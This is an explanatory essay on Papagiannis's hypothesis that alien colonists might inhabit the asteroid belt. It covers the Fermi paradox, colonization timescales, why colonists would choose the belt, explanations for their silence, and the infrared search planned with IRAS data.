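# Papagiannis's hypothesis of extraterrestrial colonies in the asteroid belt

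## The argument that a colonized Galaxy would include our solar system

Michael Papagiannis, an astronomer at Boston University, proposed that if a civilization from another star has settled our solar system, its members most likely live in artificial habitats in the asteroid belt, the zone of small rocky bodies between Mars and Jupiter. He made the proposal in a five-page paper, *Are We all Alone, or could They be in the Asteroid Belt?* (1978). He thought the possibility remote, but he objected that astronomers had begun to conclude from the absence of visitors on Earth that humans are alone in the Galaxy, before anyone had searched the solar system.

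Papagiannis (1932–1997) trained as a chemical engineer in Athens and earned his doctorate at Harvard under the physicist Edward Purcell, according to the Hellenic Astronomical Society's biography, *Παπαγιάννης Μιχαήλ (PhD)*. In 1979 he organized a one-day session on the search for life at the General Assembly of the International Astronomical Union in Montreal. When the Union set up a commission on the subject in 1982, he became its first president (Papagiannis 1989, in *Bioastronomy*).

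### Fermi's question and the Drake formula

At lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his companions where everybody was. The Fermi paradox, now named after him, is the tension between the reasons to expect many old civilizations in the Galaxy and the lack of any sign of them. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, used letters that the surviving companions wrote in 1984 to argue that Fermi meant something else. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. Papagiannis later presumed that Fermi had reached the same conclusion as he had, but York's letter does not support this. The problem remains regardless of what Fermi meant. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, calls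 it the central problem for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whatever its name.

The reasons to expect company came mostly from a piece of arithmetic. Frank Drake, who in 1960 made the first radio search for alien signals, drew up a formula for a meeting the following year:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

In Drake's formula, N is the number of communicating civilizations in the Galaxy now. R is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets where life appears, the fraction of these where it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of these where intelligent life starts to communicate. L is the average time a civilization keeps communicating. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures* that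 Drake meant the formula to organize the meeting, but people filled in the numbers anyway. Carl Sagan got around a million civilizations and called such estimates little better than guesses, in an essay that the North American AstroPhysical Observatory (NAAPO) keeps online.

Papagiannis's argument depends on the total number of civilizations that have arisen over the Galaxy's whole history, because any of them could have set out to colonize it. His companion paper, *Could we be the only advanced technological civilization in our Galaxy* (1978), gives a total of about a billion. This is compatible with a million civilizations existing at once. A billion civilizations in ten billion years is one every ten years, so a million would coexist if each lasted about ten million years.

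Numbers like these made listening for radio signals look promising through the 1960s and early 1970s, but opinion then became more pessimistic. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He argued that if others existed, they would eventually have colonized the Galaxy, so their absence from Earth means that they do not exist. Hart considered and rejected four other kinds of explanation (travel is infeasible, they chose not to come, they have not had time, they came and did not stay). He added that an extensive radio search was probably a waste of time and money.

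Eric Jones calculated in 1976 how fast settlement would spread and reached a similar conclusion. In *Where is everybody?* (1978), published the same year as Papagiannis's paper, von Hoerner found it hard to avoid the conclusion that humans are unique, and even harder to accept it. In 1980, Frank Tipler extended Hart's argument to self-replicating machines, which he thought could explore the Galaxy in under 300 million years, and concluded that humans are probably alone in the universe. Gray quotes Senator William Proxmire using very similar reasoning when he ended NASA's SETI program in 1981.

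### The steps of the argument

Papagiannis accepted most of Hart's reasoning and stopped short of his conclusion. His own argument runs as follows.

1. Life tends to expand into all the space available to it.
2. Advanced civilizations can travel between the stars with relative ease.
3. Once one of them starts, its descendants settle the entire Galaxy in a time very short compared with the Galaxy's age.
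4. So if civilizations have been common, colonists reached our solar system hundreds of millions of years ago.
5. Conversely, if nobody else lives in our solar system, then most probably nobody else lives anywhere in the Galaxy.

Hart based this argument on the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, which he called Fact A. But step 5 requires that they be absent from the whole solar system, and Fact A doesn't establish that. The difference matters because Papagiannis had in mind colonists who lived in space habitats and had no need to settle on a planet.

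The colonists in Papagiannis's argument live in space colonies, which are large, self-sufficient habitats. Papagiannis (1985) explains in *An Infrared Search in Our Solar System* that most people in the 1950s and 1960s ruled out interstellar travel because a round trip within part of a human lifetime requires about half the speed of light. A habitat in which generations live and die could instead travel for centuries at 1 to 5 percent of the speed of light, which he thought nuclear fusion could achieve. Its inhabitants would also have little use for Earth-like planets, so practically every star becomes a possible destination.

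### How long colonization takes

If colonists move in hops of 10 light-years at 2 percent of the speed of light, each hop takes 500 years. The new colony then needs time to grow before it can send out its own ship. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, write the speed of the frontier, in the simplest case, as the length of a hop divided by the sum of the travel time and this pause. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it would take about 10,000 hops.

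| Pause after each hop | Time per hop | Time to cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 500 years | 5 million years |
| 500 years | 1,000 years | 10 million years |
| 10,000 years | 10,500 years | 105 million years |
| 100,000 years | 100,500 years | about 1 billion years |
| 1 million years | 1,000,500 years | about 10 billion years |

Only the time in the last row approaches the age of the Galaxy. The ships' speed hardly matters once the pause is long, so the dispute over step 3 is about how long colonies wait.

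Hart assumed faster ships, traveling at a tenth of the speed of light, and calculated that crossing the Galaxy would take 650,000 years without pauses and about twice that with them. Papagiannis took his figure of ten million years from Jones. *Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan, 1978) reports that Jones's ships also flew at a tenth of the speed of light and that his frontier advanced at about a tenth of the ships' speed. Those ships are faster than any Papagiannis assumed, but using Jones's figure introduces little error. With 10-light-year hops, Jones's frontier speed implies a pause of about 900 years, and ships traveling at 2 percent of the speed of light with the same pause would cross the Galaxy in 14 million years.

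### Whether civilizations would expand

The physicist Claudius Gros doubted step 1, which is an analogy with life on Earth. According to the summary of his work in Centauri Dreams' *On Expansion into the Galaxy* (2005), he notes that birth rates are falling in industrialized countries and that people now cite intellectual and emotional reasons, rather than overcrowding, for going into space.

Overcrowding would be a poor reason to colonize other stars. Newman and Sagan take up a calculation by von Hoerner, in which a population that grows by 2 percent a year needs 2 percent more territory each year, so the radius of the settled region must grow by about two-thirds of a percent. Once that radius reaches 150 light-years, the frontier must advance at the speed of light. At present densities, humanity would reach this limit in about 500 years. Any civilization that lasts must therefore keep its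 population nearly steady, whether or not it travels between stars.

Hart answered objections about motive by arguing that a lack of interest might explain why the inhabitants of one star stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but it could explain Fact A only if it held for every species at every date. This reply is strong against cultural explanations, because cultures differ and change. It is weaker against a constraint that applies to every species, such as the limit on population growth. However, that limit removes only one motive for colonization, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues observe that population pressure probably does not explain most human migrations.

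### The cost of the trip

Drake (1985) thought that the energy needed for interstellar travel would constrain every civilization. Sending one kilogram to another star at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, while putting it into a space colony near its home planet takes about 6 × 10⁷ joules. Drake raised this ratio of seven million to about a hundred million to allow for braking at the destination and other losses. By his estimate, even a minimal mission without braking would use a hundred times the energy that the United States then produced in a year. A civilization short of room would do far better to build habitats around its own star, where the sunlight could support about 10²² people. Drake allowed that a few civilizations might launch a mission or two, but he expected them to stop once they saw how much energy it took.

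Papagiannis's colonists are slower, and kinetic energy goes as the square of speed. At 2 percent of the speed of light each kilogram needs 25 times less energy, and the ratio before braking drops to about 300,000. Fuel becomes a minor item. Hart's rough formula gives a ship at a tenth of the speed of light about nine times its own weight in hydrogen, for starting and stopping; at 2 percent the same formula gives less than a fifth of the ship's weight. (Hart set aside much worse figures from Purcell, Papagiannis's old supervisor, because Purcell had considered only flight near the speed of light.)

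However, a habitat that supports people for five centuries has to be heavy. Drake's figures imply a ship of about 20,000 tonnes. A million-tonne colony travelling at 2 percent of the speed of light would have about 2 × 10²² joules of kinetic energy, more than twice the energy of Drake's mission despite its lower speed. Drake reasonably calls interstellar colonization a bad way to gain living space, but a civilization might do it for another reason, and the argument requires only one civilization that does.

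### Slow frontiers and half-empty galaxies

Newman and Sagan disputed the timing of colonization, arguing that Hart had confused the speed of a spacecraft with the speed at which the frontier advances. They used a historical analogy: Phoenicians settled Carthage, Carthaginians settled Iberian ports, Iberians reached America, and Americans now explore the solar system, with centuries or millennia between one venture and the next.

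Newman and Sagan modeled expansion as diffusion, like ink spreading through still water. A walker who picks each direction at random ends up only about √n steps from the start after n steps, and so needs some 100 million steps to get 10,000 steps away. Population growth speeds up expansion by pushing settlers outward, but Newman and Sagan assumed very little growth. In their 1978 preprint, they calculated that a wave of colonization from the nearest civilization could have reached Earth only if that civilization lasted more than 30 million years, or 13 billion years if its population did not grow at all. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report a threshold of 3 million years for the version published in 1981. Newman and Sagan thought longer colonizing phases implausible. In their view, colonists have not reached Earth because there are too many worlds to colonize in the time available.

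That result assumes that only crowded planets send out settlers, which is hard to reconcile with their own point that emigration does not relieve crowding. It also assumes that stars stand still. Stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometers per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and carry their settlements with them. At that speed a frontier crosses 100,000 light-years in about a billion years, the same time the table gives for 100,000-year pauses. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore estimate that, where destinations are plentiful, the frontier moves at the speed of the ships, including pauses, or the speed of the stars, whichever is greater. This makes the table's ten-billion-year figure too long, and they conclude that settlers could readily fill the Milky Way, so step 3 remains fairly plausible.

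The same study gives stronger reasons to doubt step 5. If settlements die out as well as spread, the Galaxy reaches a balance in which settlers occupy only some of the systems open to them, and chance produces long-lived clusters of settled stars among large regions that stay empty. If the Sun lies in one of the empty regions, Fact A is true even though the Galaxy is inhabited.

Papagiannis has a partial defense that Hart lacks. Gaps open most easily when good destinations are scarce, and in the model, ships with a range of 10 light-years can reach about 2.3 × f destinations, where f is the fraction of stars that settlers can use. This fraction may be tiny if settlers need a habitable planet, but it should be close to 1 if they live in space colonies and want only energy and raw materials. The possibility that colonies die out is harder to answer. One of the argument's hidden assumptions,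 according to Gray, is that a fully colonized Galaxy would stay that way for millions or billions of years, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 guarantees this.

### Very small or very large

At a meeting in Montreal in 1979, four speakers defended different views of N, the number of technological civilizations in the Galaxy. Hart argued that N is very small, T. Kuiper that it is very large, and Drake that it is somewhere in between. Papagiannis argued that it must be either very small or very large.

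On Papagiannis's premises, the Galaxy has few civilizations until one learns to cross interstellar space. Colonies then spread to most of the Galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars in about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Because this transition is so short, the Galaxy is almost certainly either nearly empty or nearly full at any randomly chosen time.

Whether a middle value is impossible depends on what keeps civilizations at home. If ten thousand civilizations exist at any one time and each lasts ten thousand years, a new one arises every year, which makes ten billion over the history of the Galaxy. If each chooses independently, the middle value is likely to hold only when the chance that any given one starts a lasting wave of colonization is below about one in ten billion. That is very hard to believe, so Papagiannis's argument is strong in this case. But if a common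 cause holds them all back, the number of civilizations makes no difference and the middle value remains possible. The energy requirements Drake describes could be such a cause, and so could short lifetimes. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that civilizations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap in time and still never detect or reach one another. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) simulates many random combinations of assumptions and finds that those consistent with no contact tend toward short-lived civilizations, though they form a continuum with no sharp clusters.

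Papagiannis's argument has a further problem if the Galaxy is only partly settled. If one star in a hundred has a colony, and each colony counts as a civilization, N is still about two billion. That is "very large," but it no longer guarantees that the Sun is among the colonized stars.

Another all-or-nothing argument does not depend on interstellar travel. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) describes a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone who pours an unknown chemical into many beakers of the same water should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or nearly none. If planets resemble the beakers, life arises on almost every suitable planet or on almost none. Jaynes's argument resembles Papagiannis's position only superficially, because it concerns how readily life begins.

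Papagiannis leaned toward a populated Galaxy, and Schenkel recalls in *Remembering Michael Papagiannis* that he thought advanced extraterrestrials very probable. By 1985 he had decided that only searches, not debate, could settle the matter, because nobody knows how civilizations far older than ours behave. Researchers still disagree about how much searching has been done. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats the absence of alien artifacts as an observation that any theory has to explain. Vidal and colleagues call Hart's and Tipler's conclusion flawed because hardly anyone has looked, the same reason Papagiannis gave in 1978.

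## Why the asteroid belt, and why its inhabitants would be silent

Papagiannis expected colonists to reach the solar system in a habitat where their ancestors had lived for centuries, and to go on living in habitats after they arrived. Earlier writers had usually placed extraterrestrial neighbors on a planet, most often Mars, but Papagiannis thought the asteroid belt ideal because it offered enough sunlight for power and small bodies whose weak gravity would make mining easy.

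Lifting material off an asteroid takes far less energy than lifting it off a planet. One kilogram needs about 63 million joules to escape the Earth, but only about 15 joules to escape an asteroid 10 kilometers across, enough on Earth to raise it a meter and a half. Even the Moon is a worse source of material. The National Space Society says it is too small to hold an atmosphere but too massive for ships to come and go cheaply. The asteroids also contain most of what a colony would need. In 1985 Papagiannis listed metals in almost pure form, organic compounds in the carbon-rich asteroids, and possibly water ice.

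The 1985 paper adds reasons why colonists would avoid planets. They would rarely find one with breathable air, they would no longer be used to strong gravity, and if the planet had life, its viruses and bacteria might endanger them. The last two reasons are weaker than the first, since a rotating habitat can supply whatever gravity its inhabitants want, and microbes that evolved with hosts on Earth might do nothing to a visitor from elsewhere. The air is a better reason because Earth's atmosphere has had roughly its present oxygen level for only about a tenth of the planet's history. Together, though, the reasons help the hypothesis a good deal, because they explain Fact A without supposing that anyone made a decision about humans.

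### Dust and gaps

Papagiannis admitted that his suggestion would have sounded unreasonable a few years earlier, when people expected the belt to hold enough debris to endanger any spacecraft that stayed there. Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11 crossed it between 1972 and 1974 on their way to Jupiter. They detected dust with panels of gas-filled cells, which leaked when a grain punctured them. Papagiannis relied on the preliminary results, which indicated that meteoroids were hardly more concentrated in the belt than elsewhere.

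The cells registered grains of about a billionth of a gram, so the result applies better to dust than to stones. Freitas (1983), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)*, allowed for a meteorite flux that varies by a factor of ten to a thousand between 1 and 5 AU, but did not think it would much affect where a long-lived machine would park. The larger bodies are far apart. If a million asteroids more than a kilometer across were spread evenly through the belt, neighbors would be about four million kilometers apart, ten times the Earth-Moon distance.

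Papagiannis also pointed to the Kirkwood gaps, named after the astronomer Daniel Kirkwood, who noticed in the nineteenth century that very few asteroids have orbits of certain sizes. An asteroid at an average distance of 2.5 AU goes around the Sun three times while Jupiter goes around once. Jupiter therefore pulls on it repeatedly at the same few points of its orbit, and the pulls add up instead of averaging out. The orbit stretches until it crosses the path of Mars or the Earth. The asteroid then falls into the Sun or is thrown out by a close encounter, typically within a few million years. Other gaps lie at 2.82, 2.96 and 3.28 AU, where the ratios of the periods are 5:2, 7:3 and 2:1.

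Papagiannis suggested that a spaceship could stay in a gap almost indefinitely by using its engines to counteract Jupiter. This would work, but the ship would gain very little, because the gaps are in the distribution of orbit sizes and asteroids still pass through space at those distances. Asteroids travel on ellipses, so many whose average distance is 2.4 or 2.6 AU cross 2.5 AU twice per orbit, and a map of asteroid positions on any one day shows no gaps. Outside the gaps, a ship could keep its orbit without using its engines to counteract Jupiter, as asteroids there have for billions of years.

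A gap would also be a bad hiding place. Papagiannis expected colonies 1 to 10 kilometers across to escape notice because they would look like asteroids from a distance and follow the same orbits. An object that stayed for long in an orbit Jupiter should have cleared would attract attention.

### Whether the belt is still the best place without sunlight

The belt receives between a tenth and a fifth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 2.7 AU, a colony 10 kilometers across would intercept about 15 gigawatts, the output of fifteen large power stations. In 1978 this sunlight was half of Papagiannis's case for the belt. By 1985 he had decided that anyone who could travel between stars must have a powerful source of energy, probably nuclear fusion, and would not depend much on the Sun. This is surely right, since a ship that supports people for five centuries between stars has no sunlight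 for nearly all of that time. He still favored the belt, but now only for its raw materials. In a chapter for Zuckerman and Hart's *Extraterrestrials* (1995), he proposed searching the solar system for radio emission from tritium, a short-lived form of hydrogen that he expected the fusion engines of alien probes to produce.

That leaves it with more competition:

| Place | Sunlight, compared with the Earth | Energy to lift 1 kg clear of the body |
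|---|---|---|
| Earth | 100% | 63 million joules |
| Moon | 100% | 2.8 million joules |
| Mars | 43% | 13 million joules |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 13% | 130,000 joules |
| Asteroid 10 km across | 9–19% | about 15 joules |
| Callisto, a large moon of Jupiter | 4% | 3 million joules |
| Kuiper belt body 10 km across | 0.06% | about 7 joules |

Gravity makes the large moons less suitable than the asteroid belt. Once lifted off Callisto, material needs another 34 million joules per kilogram to escape from Jupiter, unless the colonists are content to stay in orbit around the planet. The Kuiper belt, the zone of icy bodies beyond Neptune, is a strong alternative. Its small bodies are as easy to mine as asteroids, it contains many times more material in total, and its ice is rich in hydrogen for fusion. Travelers from another star would also reach it first. Centauri Dreams' *The Light of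 Alien Cities* (2011) describes a proposal by Loeb and Turner to look there for artificial light. The asteroid belt still has more accessible metal and shorter journeys between bodies, though journey length may not matter to colonists used to voyages lasting centuries.

Papagiannis (1983), in *The importance of exploring the asteroid belt*, called the belt the most reasonable place in the solar system to test whether colonists had come. Because colonists with fusion would not need the Sun, this claim is easier to defend than the claim that the belt would be their ideal home. A failed search of the belt would also prove less, because step 5 of the argument requires the whole solar system to be empty, and such colonists could be 40 AU away.

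Freitas was looking for automated probes. He assumed they would come to watch the Earth and could repair themselves with hardly any new material, so he proposed searching orbits around the Earth and the Moon and the associated stable Lagrange points. He did not include the asteroid belt, which is a sensible place to look only if the visitors want to build things.

### Did mining break up the asteroids?

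Papagiannis also suggested that the colonists might have shaped the belt. Their mining could have broken the asteroids into the present fragments, and they might have cleared away loose debris for their own safety. Together, these suggestions would fit a belt with either a lot of debris or very little.

Freitas called this the idea of a giant slag heap and replied that one could read many oddities of the solar system the same way, such as Saturn's rings, Uranus's sideways tilt, Venus's backward rotation, and the backward orbit of Neptune's moon Triton. Another writer had already suggested that extraterrestrials tampered with Pluto's orbit. Freitas found no such reading persuasive without corroboration, because each oddity has a more ordinary explanation. Papagiannis had accepted the same rule earlier in his own paper, where he set aside UFO reports on the principle that events are natural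 until proven otherwise.

The standard explanation for the belt is collisions, which account for the evidence at least as well as mining does. Small bodies formed there with the rest of the solar system, but Jupiter's gravity disturbed their orbits until they collided at several kilometers per second, too fast to stick together and grow into a planet. Jupiter also helped eject most of the original material, and what remains has about 3 percent of the Moon's mass. The remaining bodies have been breaking one another up ever since. Astronomers can identify families of asteroids with similar orbits and compositions, each made up of pieces of a single shattered body. Iron meteorites come from the metal cores of bodies that melted when young and later lost their outer layers in collisions. The numbers of large and small asteroids also roughly follow the pattern that repeated shattering should produce.

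According to Popular Science's *To Find Intelligent ETs, First Look for Signs of Mining*, Duncan Forgan and Martin Elvis expect mining to change the proportions of chemical elements in an asteroid belt, use up the large bodies first, and raise dust that absorbs starlight and gives off heat. They were writing about other stars, and they concede that each of these signs can also arise naturally. Our own belt, however, still has its large bodies.

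Freitas makes the same point much more forcefully. He calculates that colonists with self-replicating machines could turn the whole belt into habitats in less than 10,000 years, so Ceres and Pallas should be missing. Papagiannis's colonists have supposedly been here for hundreds of millions of years. Even slow growth would be enough to match Freitas's figure. The belt has about 2.4 billion times the mass of a billion-tonne colony, so a colony that size would use it up in about 31 doublings, which would take about 9,300 years at one doubling every 300 years.

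They must therefore have stopped growing almost as soon as they arrived. That is possible, and any civilization that lasts has to stop growing eventually. But step 1 of the argument was that life expands into all the space available to it, yet the belt's abundant raw materials are nearly untouched. Papagiannis needs colonists who expand across 100,000 light-years and then stop on reaching the asteroids. This seems to me a more serious problem than any involving the slag heap, although it would not arise if the colonists treated each star as a small permanent outpost.

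### Four explanations of the silence

Colonists in the belt would know about the Earth, so Papagiannis had to explain why they have not made contact. In 1978 he suggested that they were confused and undecided, which he thought was the simplest explanation and therefore perhaps the most probable. In his account, nobody on Earth had been worth talking to for millions of years. Then, within about 50 years, humans acquired aircraft, radio, nuclear bombs and spacecraft. The colonists might still be debating whether to crush humanity or help it, and waiting to see what humans do with themselves.

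This explanation assumes little. It doesn't require anyone to keep a policy for millions of years, and although the 50 years have since become about 100, that is still a short time for a civilization of that age. However, distance can't explain the delay. Radio signals cross the entire belt in under an hour, so the colonies could consult one another quickly.

Papagiannis also mentioned the zoo hypothesis. John Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that extraterrestrials may be almost everywhere and have set us aside in a kind of wilderness area. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) took a motive from Kuiper and Morris, that full contact would end humanity's own development because humans could only learn what others already knew. But searching the belt would be pointless if Ball's original prediction is right. The 1973 paper, which Nielsen (2015) quotes in *The Zoo Hypothesis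 as Thought Experiment*, predicts that we shall never find the zookeepers, because they do not want us to and have the technology to prevent it.

By 1985 Papagiannis preferred a "galactic quarantine," in which the colonists wait to see whether humanity survives its technological crisis before they admit it to galactic society. He cited his 1978 paper for this idea, but in that paper the colonists were still undecided. The quarantine hypothesis predicts eventual contact if humanity survives, which Ball's zoo hypothesis does not. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) attributes a similar idea to the astronomer David Brin, in which observers wait until a species is mature enough to join a galactic club.

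His last explanation for the silence fits the asteroid belt badly. Papagiannis (1988), in *Regional Jurisdiction in Our Galaxy*, supposed that 100,000 to a million old civilizations share a communications network and have divided the Galaxy among themselves, so that only the nearest one is responsible for contacting us. It may not have had the time or the wish to do so. A year later, he added that if it is 100 light-years away, our first radio broadcasts have not reached it yet. With so few civilizations among 200 billion stars, the nearest would typically be even farther away, at 200 to 450 light-years.

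This is a reasonable explanation for the failure of radio searches, but it assumes a Galaxy with a million civilizations, the middle value that Papagiannis had argued against in Montreal in 1979. If the responsible civilization had an outpost in the asteroid belt, it would also have received our broadcasts within an hour of transmission.

### Whether every colony would keep quiet

Hart objected that an explanation based on motive must hold for every species at every date. This objection is weaker against silence in the belt, because hiding from astronomers has mattered for a few centuries at most. The colonies would all have to agree to stay silent, but only for that long rather than for hundreds of millions of years.

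Silence is harder to maintain when there are more colonies. Suppose that each colony has a 1 percent chance per century of breaking the silence, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stay quiet for a century is then about 90 percent for ten colonies, but about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. A large population therefore needs either an authority that can enforce silence or a reason to stay quiet that every colony shares.

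Keeping outsiders away is harder still. A correspondent in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) points out that a preserve's keepers must tell other civilizations to stay away, and that shooting at arriving starships is a clumsy way to do this and may start a war. Papagiannis's version handles this problem better than Ball's, because colonists already living in the solar system could meet newcomers and talk to them.

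The colonists' early history is a bigger problem for any version of the hypothesis in which they are hiding. Settlers who arrived hundreds of millions of years ago had nobody to hide from, so they would have built wherever they liked and used radio freely. They might also have left quarries on the Moon, where marks of that size last for hundreds of millions of years. To be hidden now, they would have had to remove the traces when humans appeared, or to have lived inconspicuously from the start for some other reason.

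Freitas expects interstellar habitats to recycle old machinery because they must be nearly closed systems. According to the summary in Brin's *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), nobody outside a narrow communication beam would detect it. Brin also suggests that people who prefer living in space might break up planets for materials, or might value them as nurseries for new life and leave them alone. The second possibility would fit Papagiannis's hypothesis, but Freitas argues that anyone who valued an inhabited system that highly would build their factories in an empty one and send only probes here.

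### Present but unrecognized

Papagiannis sorted answers to the Fermi paradox into three groups: interstellar travel is too expensive, colonization is too slow to have reached us, or colonists are here and have chosen not to reveal themselves. He put his own hypothesis in the third group, with the zoo hypothesis. It only partly fits there, because colonies that look like asteroids from a distance could go unnoticed without their inhabitants trying to hide, and the inhabitants might not care whether humans find them. Ball lists indifference as a separate answer, which he considers likely but unpopular because it makes humanity seem unimportant.

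Whether a search is worth making depends on whether the colonists are hiding. Hart complained that nobody had proposed a scientific test of the zoo hypothesis, and Freitas agreed that no search could find a perfectly concealed object. Freitas expected evidence only from extraterrestrials who do not mind being found, or who at least take no special trouble to hide. Such colonists would still have to get rid of the heat from whatever power they use.

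## How infrared light could reveal a colony, and the IRAS search

In a single sentence in 1978, Papagiannis suggested three ways to find a colony in the asteroid belt. Radio telescopes might pick up noise leaking from it, infrared telescopes might find an object that is too warm for its distance from the Sun, and spacecraft sent to the belt might eavesdrop on the colonists or photograph their habitats. Only the infrared method became a detailed project, in 1985.

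Radio is by far the most sensitive of the three if a colony is transmitting. In a review from 1988/89, Papagiannis reports that a telescope like the 305-meter Arecibo dish could detect the US Navy's space surveillance radar in Texas from 20 light-years away. The asteroid belt is about half a million times closer than that, so a similar transmitter there could be some 250 billion times weaker and still be detectable. But colonists who use cables, lasers or narrow radio beams might leak nothing toward the Earth. Asteroids are so far apart that a spacecraft can visit only a few, and its operators have to know in advance which ones are worth visiting.

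An infrared survey can check thousands of objects and supply that list, which is why Papagiannis called it "an ideal screening test."

### Waste heat

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for civilizations by their heat. According to *Some Thoughts on Dyson Spheres* (2016), he thought population pressure might lead a civilization to surround its star with a huge number of separately orbiting colonies. If the swarm were dense enough to block the star, a distant observer would see a point of infrared light instead. However efficiently the colonists used their energy, it would eventually emerge as waste heat. Dyson recommended searching at a wavelength of about 10 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), according to *Interstellar Probes*. Objects near room temperature are brightest at about that wavelength.

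Papagiannis applied the idea to single objects in our own solar system, where heat is a less distinctive sign of technology. A Dyson swarm powered entirely by starlight is conspicuous because it turns the star's light, which is mostly visible and near-infrared, into heat. An asteroid also turns sunlight into heat, so a colony in the belt stands out only if it gives off more heat than a rock would, or gives it off at a higher temperature.

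### How warm an asteroid should be

At the Earth's distance, sunlight delivers S = 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. At a distance of d AU it delivers S/d². A sphere of radius R that reflects a fraction A of this light absorbs

πR² × (1 − A) × S/d²

watts. If its whole surface has the same temperature T, and it radiates as well as any body can, it gives off

4πR² × σT⁴

watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in the same units. The sphere warms or cools until the two amounts are equal, at what astronomers call its equilibrium temperature:

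T = [S(1 − A) / (4σd²)]^¼ ≈ 278 K × (1 − A)^¼ / √d

The radius cancels out, so a pebble and a large asteroid at the same distance from the Sun should have the same temperature. A perfectly dark body at 2.7 AU, near the middle of the belt, should be at about 169 K (−104 °C). One that reflects a fifth of the light would be only about 9 degrees colder. The temperature of a natural object therefore depends mostly on its distance from the Sun, which astronomers can calculate from its orbit.

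If the body were a colony 5 kilometers across, it would radiate about 3.7 gigawatts at 169 K, all of it absorbed sunlight. If its surface were at 300 K, a warm room temperature, it would radiate about 36 gigawatts and have to produce some 32 of them itself. That would supply about three million people at 10 kilowatts each, roughly the American rate of energy use.

Comparing a body's brightness at two wavelengths can reveal this extra power. One wavelength is not enough, because a faint source could be small and hot or large and cool. At 169 K, a body of any size is 0.22 times as bright at 12 microns as at 25 microns, while at 300 K the ratio is 0.98. A weaker power source would raise the ratio less. One gigawatt would warm the 5-kilometer colony to 180 K, for a ratio of 0.27, and ten gigawatts would warm it to 235 K, for a ratio of 0.59.

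The test is harder to apply to real asteroids than these figures suggest. The formula spreads the heat evenly over the surface, but on a slowly rotating asteroid at 2.7 AU the spot directly under the Sun can reach 240 K, and an observer near the Earth sees mostly the sunlit side. The standard thermal model for asteroids allows for this and gives a ratio of about 0.6 at that distance. A colony producing ten gigawatts could easily be mistaken for a natural asteroid, although one at 300 K should still be distinguishable.

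### Colonies that look cold, and colonies that look hot

A colony powered only by the sunlight it intercepts gives off as much energy as it takes in, just as a rock does, even if it first uses that energy to grow food or run factories. Its exterior doesn't have to be warm either, since a well-insulated habitat can be at a comfortable 300 K inside and 169 K on its outer surface.

Such a colony could still look hot if it collected sunlight over a large area and radiated the heat from a small one. At 2.7 AU, mirrors with the total area of a disc 15 kilometers across would gather the missing 32 gigawatts. Directing that sunlight onto the 5-kilometer sphere would heat it to 300 K without an internal power source. The mirrors could stay cool and emit little infrared light. Colonists with fusion power, which Papagiannis thought more likely, would need no mirrors.

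The 32 gigawatts could also leave from a much larger surface, only slightly warmer than its surroundings. Colonists would also have a good engineering reason to point their radiators away from the Sun, since a radiator works best when it faces cold, dark sky. From 2.7 AU the Earth never appears more than 22 degrees from the Sun, so those radiators would face away from Earth too. The infrared test can therefore miss colonists who are not trying to hide. Excess infrared would be a good reason to look more closely at an object, but a normal temperature would show only that the object does not send much extra heat toward Earth.

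### IRAS and the asteroid workshops

The data for such a test came from the Infrared Astronomical Satellite, IRAS, which surveyed the sky between January and November 1983. Liquid helium cooled the mirrors of its 57-centimeter telescope to below 10 K, because a warm telescope would have glowed at the wavelengths IRAS observed. The survey ended when the helium ran out. By then IRAS had covered about 96 percent of the sky in four bands, centered at 12, 25, 60 and 100 microns.

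As IRAS scanned the sky, every source crossed at least two detectors in each band within seconds, which let astronomers reject signals from stray particles. The satellite normally scanned the same strip again on its next orbit, about 100 minutes later, then made another pair of scans after a week or so and, in most cases, a third pair some months later. Asteroids moved between scans relative to the stars and galaxies.

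Those moving objects were originally a nuisance, because the mission's planners meant to study only sources beyond the solar system. Tedesco, Veeder and colleagues (1992) write in *The IRAS Minor Planet Survey* that asteroid researchers met near Monterey, California, in April 1980 to work out whether IRAS could survey asteroids as well. NASA agreed to a parallel program, and scientists then advised on the data in a series of workshops. Papagiannis was one of the thirty to forty who took part.

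In 1985 Papagiannis expected the workshops to produce a list of more than 10,000 solar system objects by the end of the year. He planned to start searching it early in 1986 for anything considerably hotter than its distance from the Sun could explain. He recognized that the software might discard an object because its spectrum was so strange, in which case he would have to go back to the larger files from which the list had been made.

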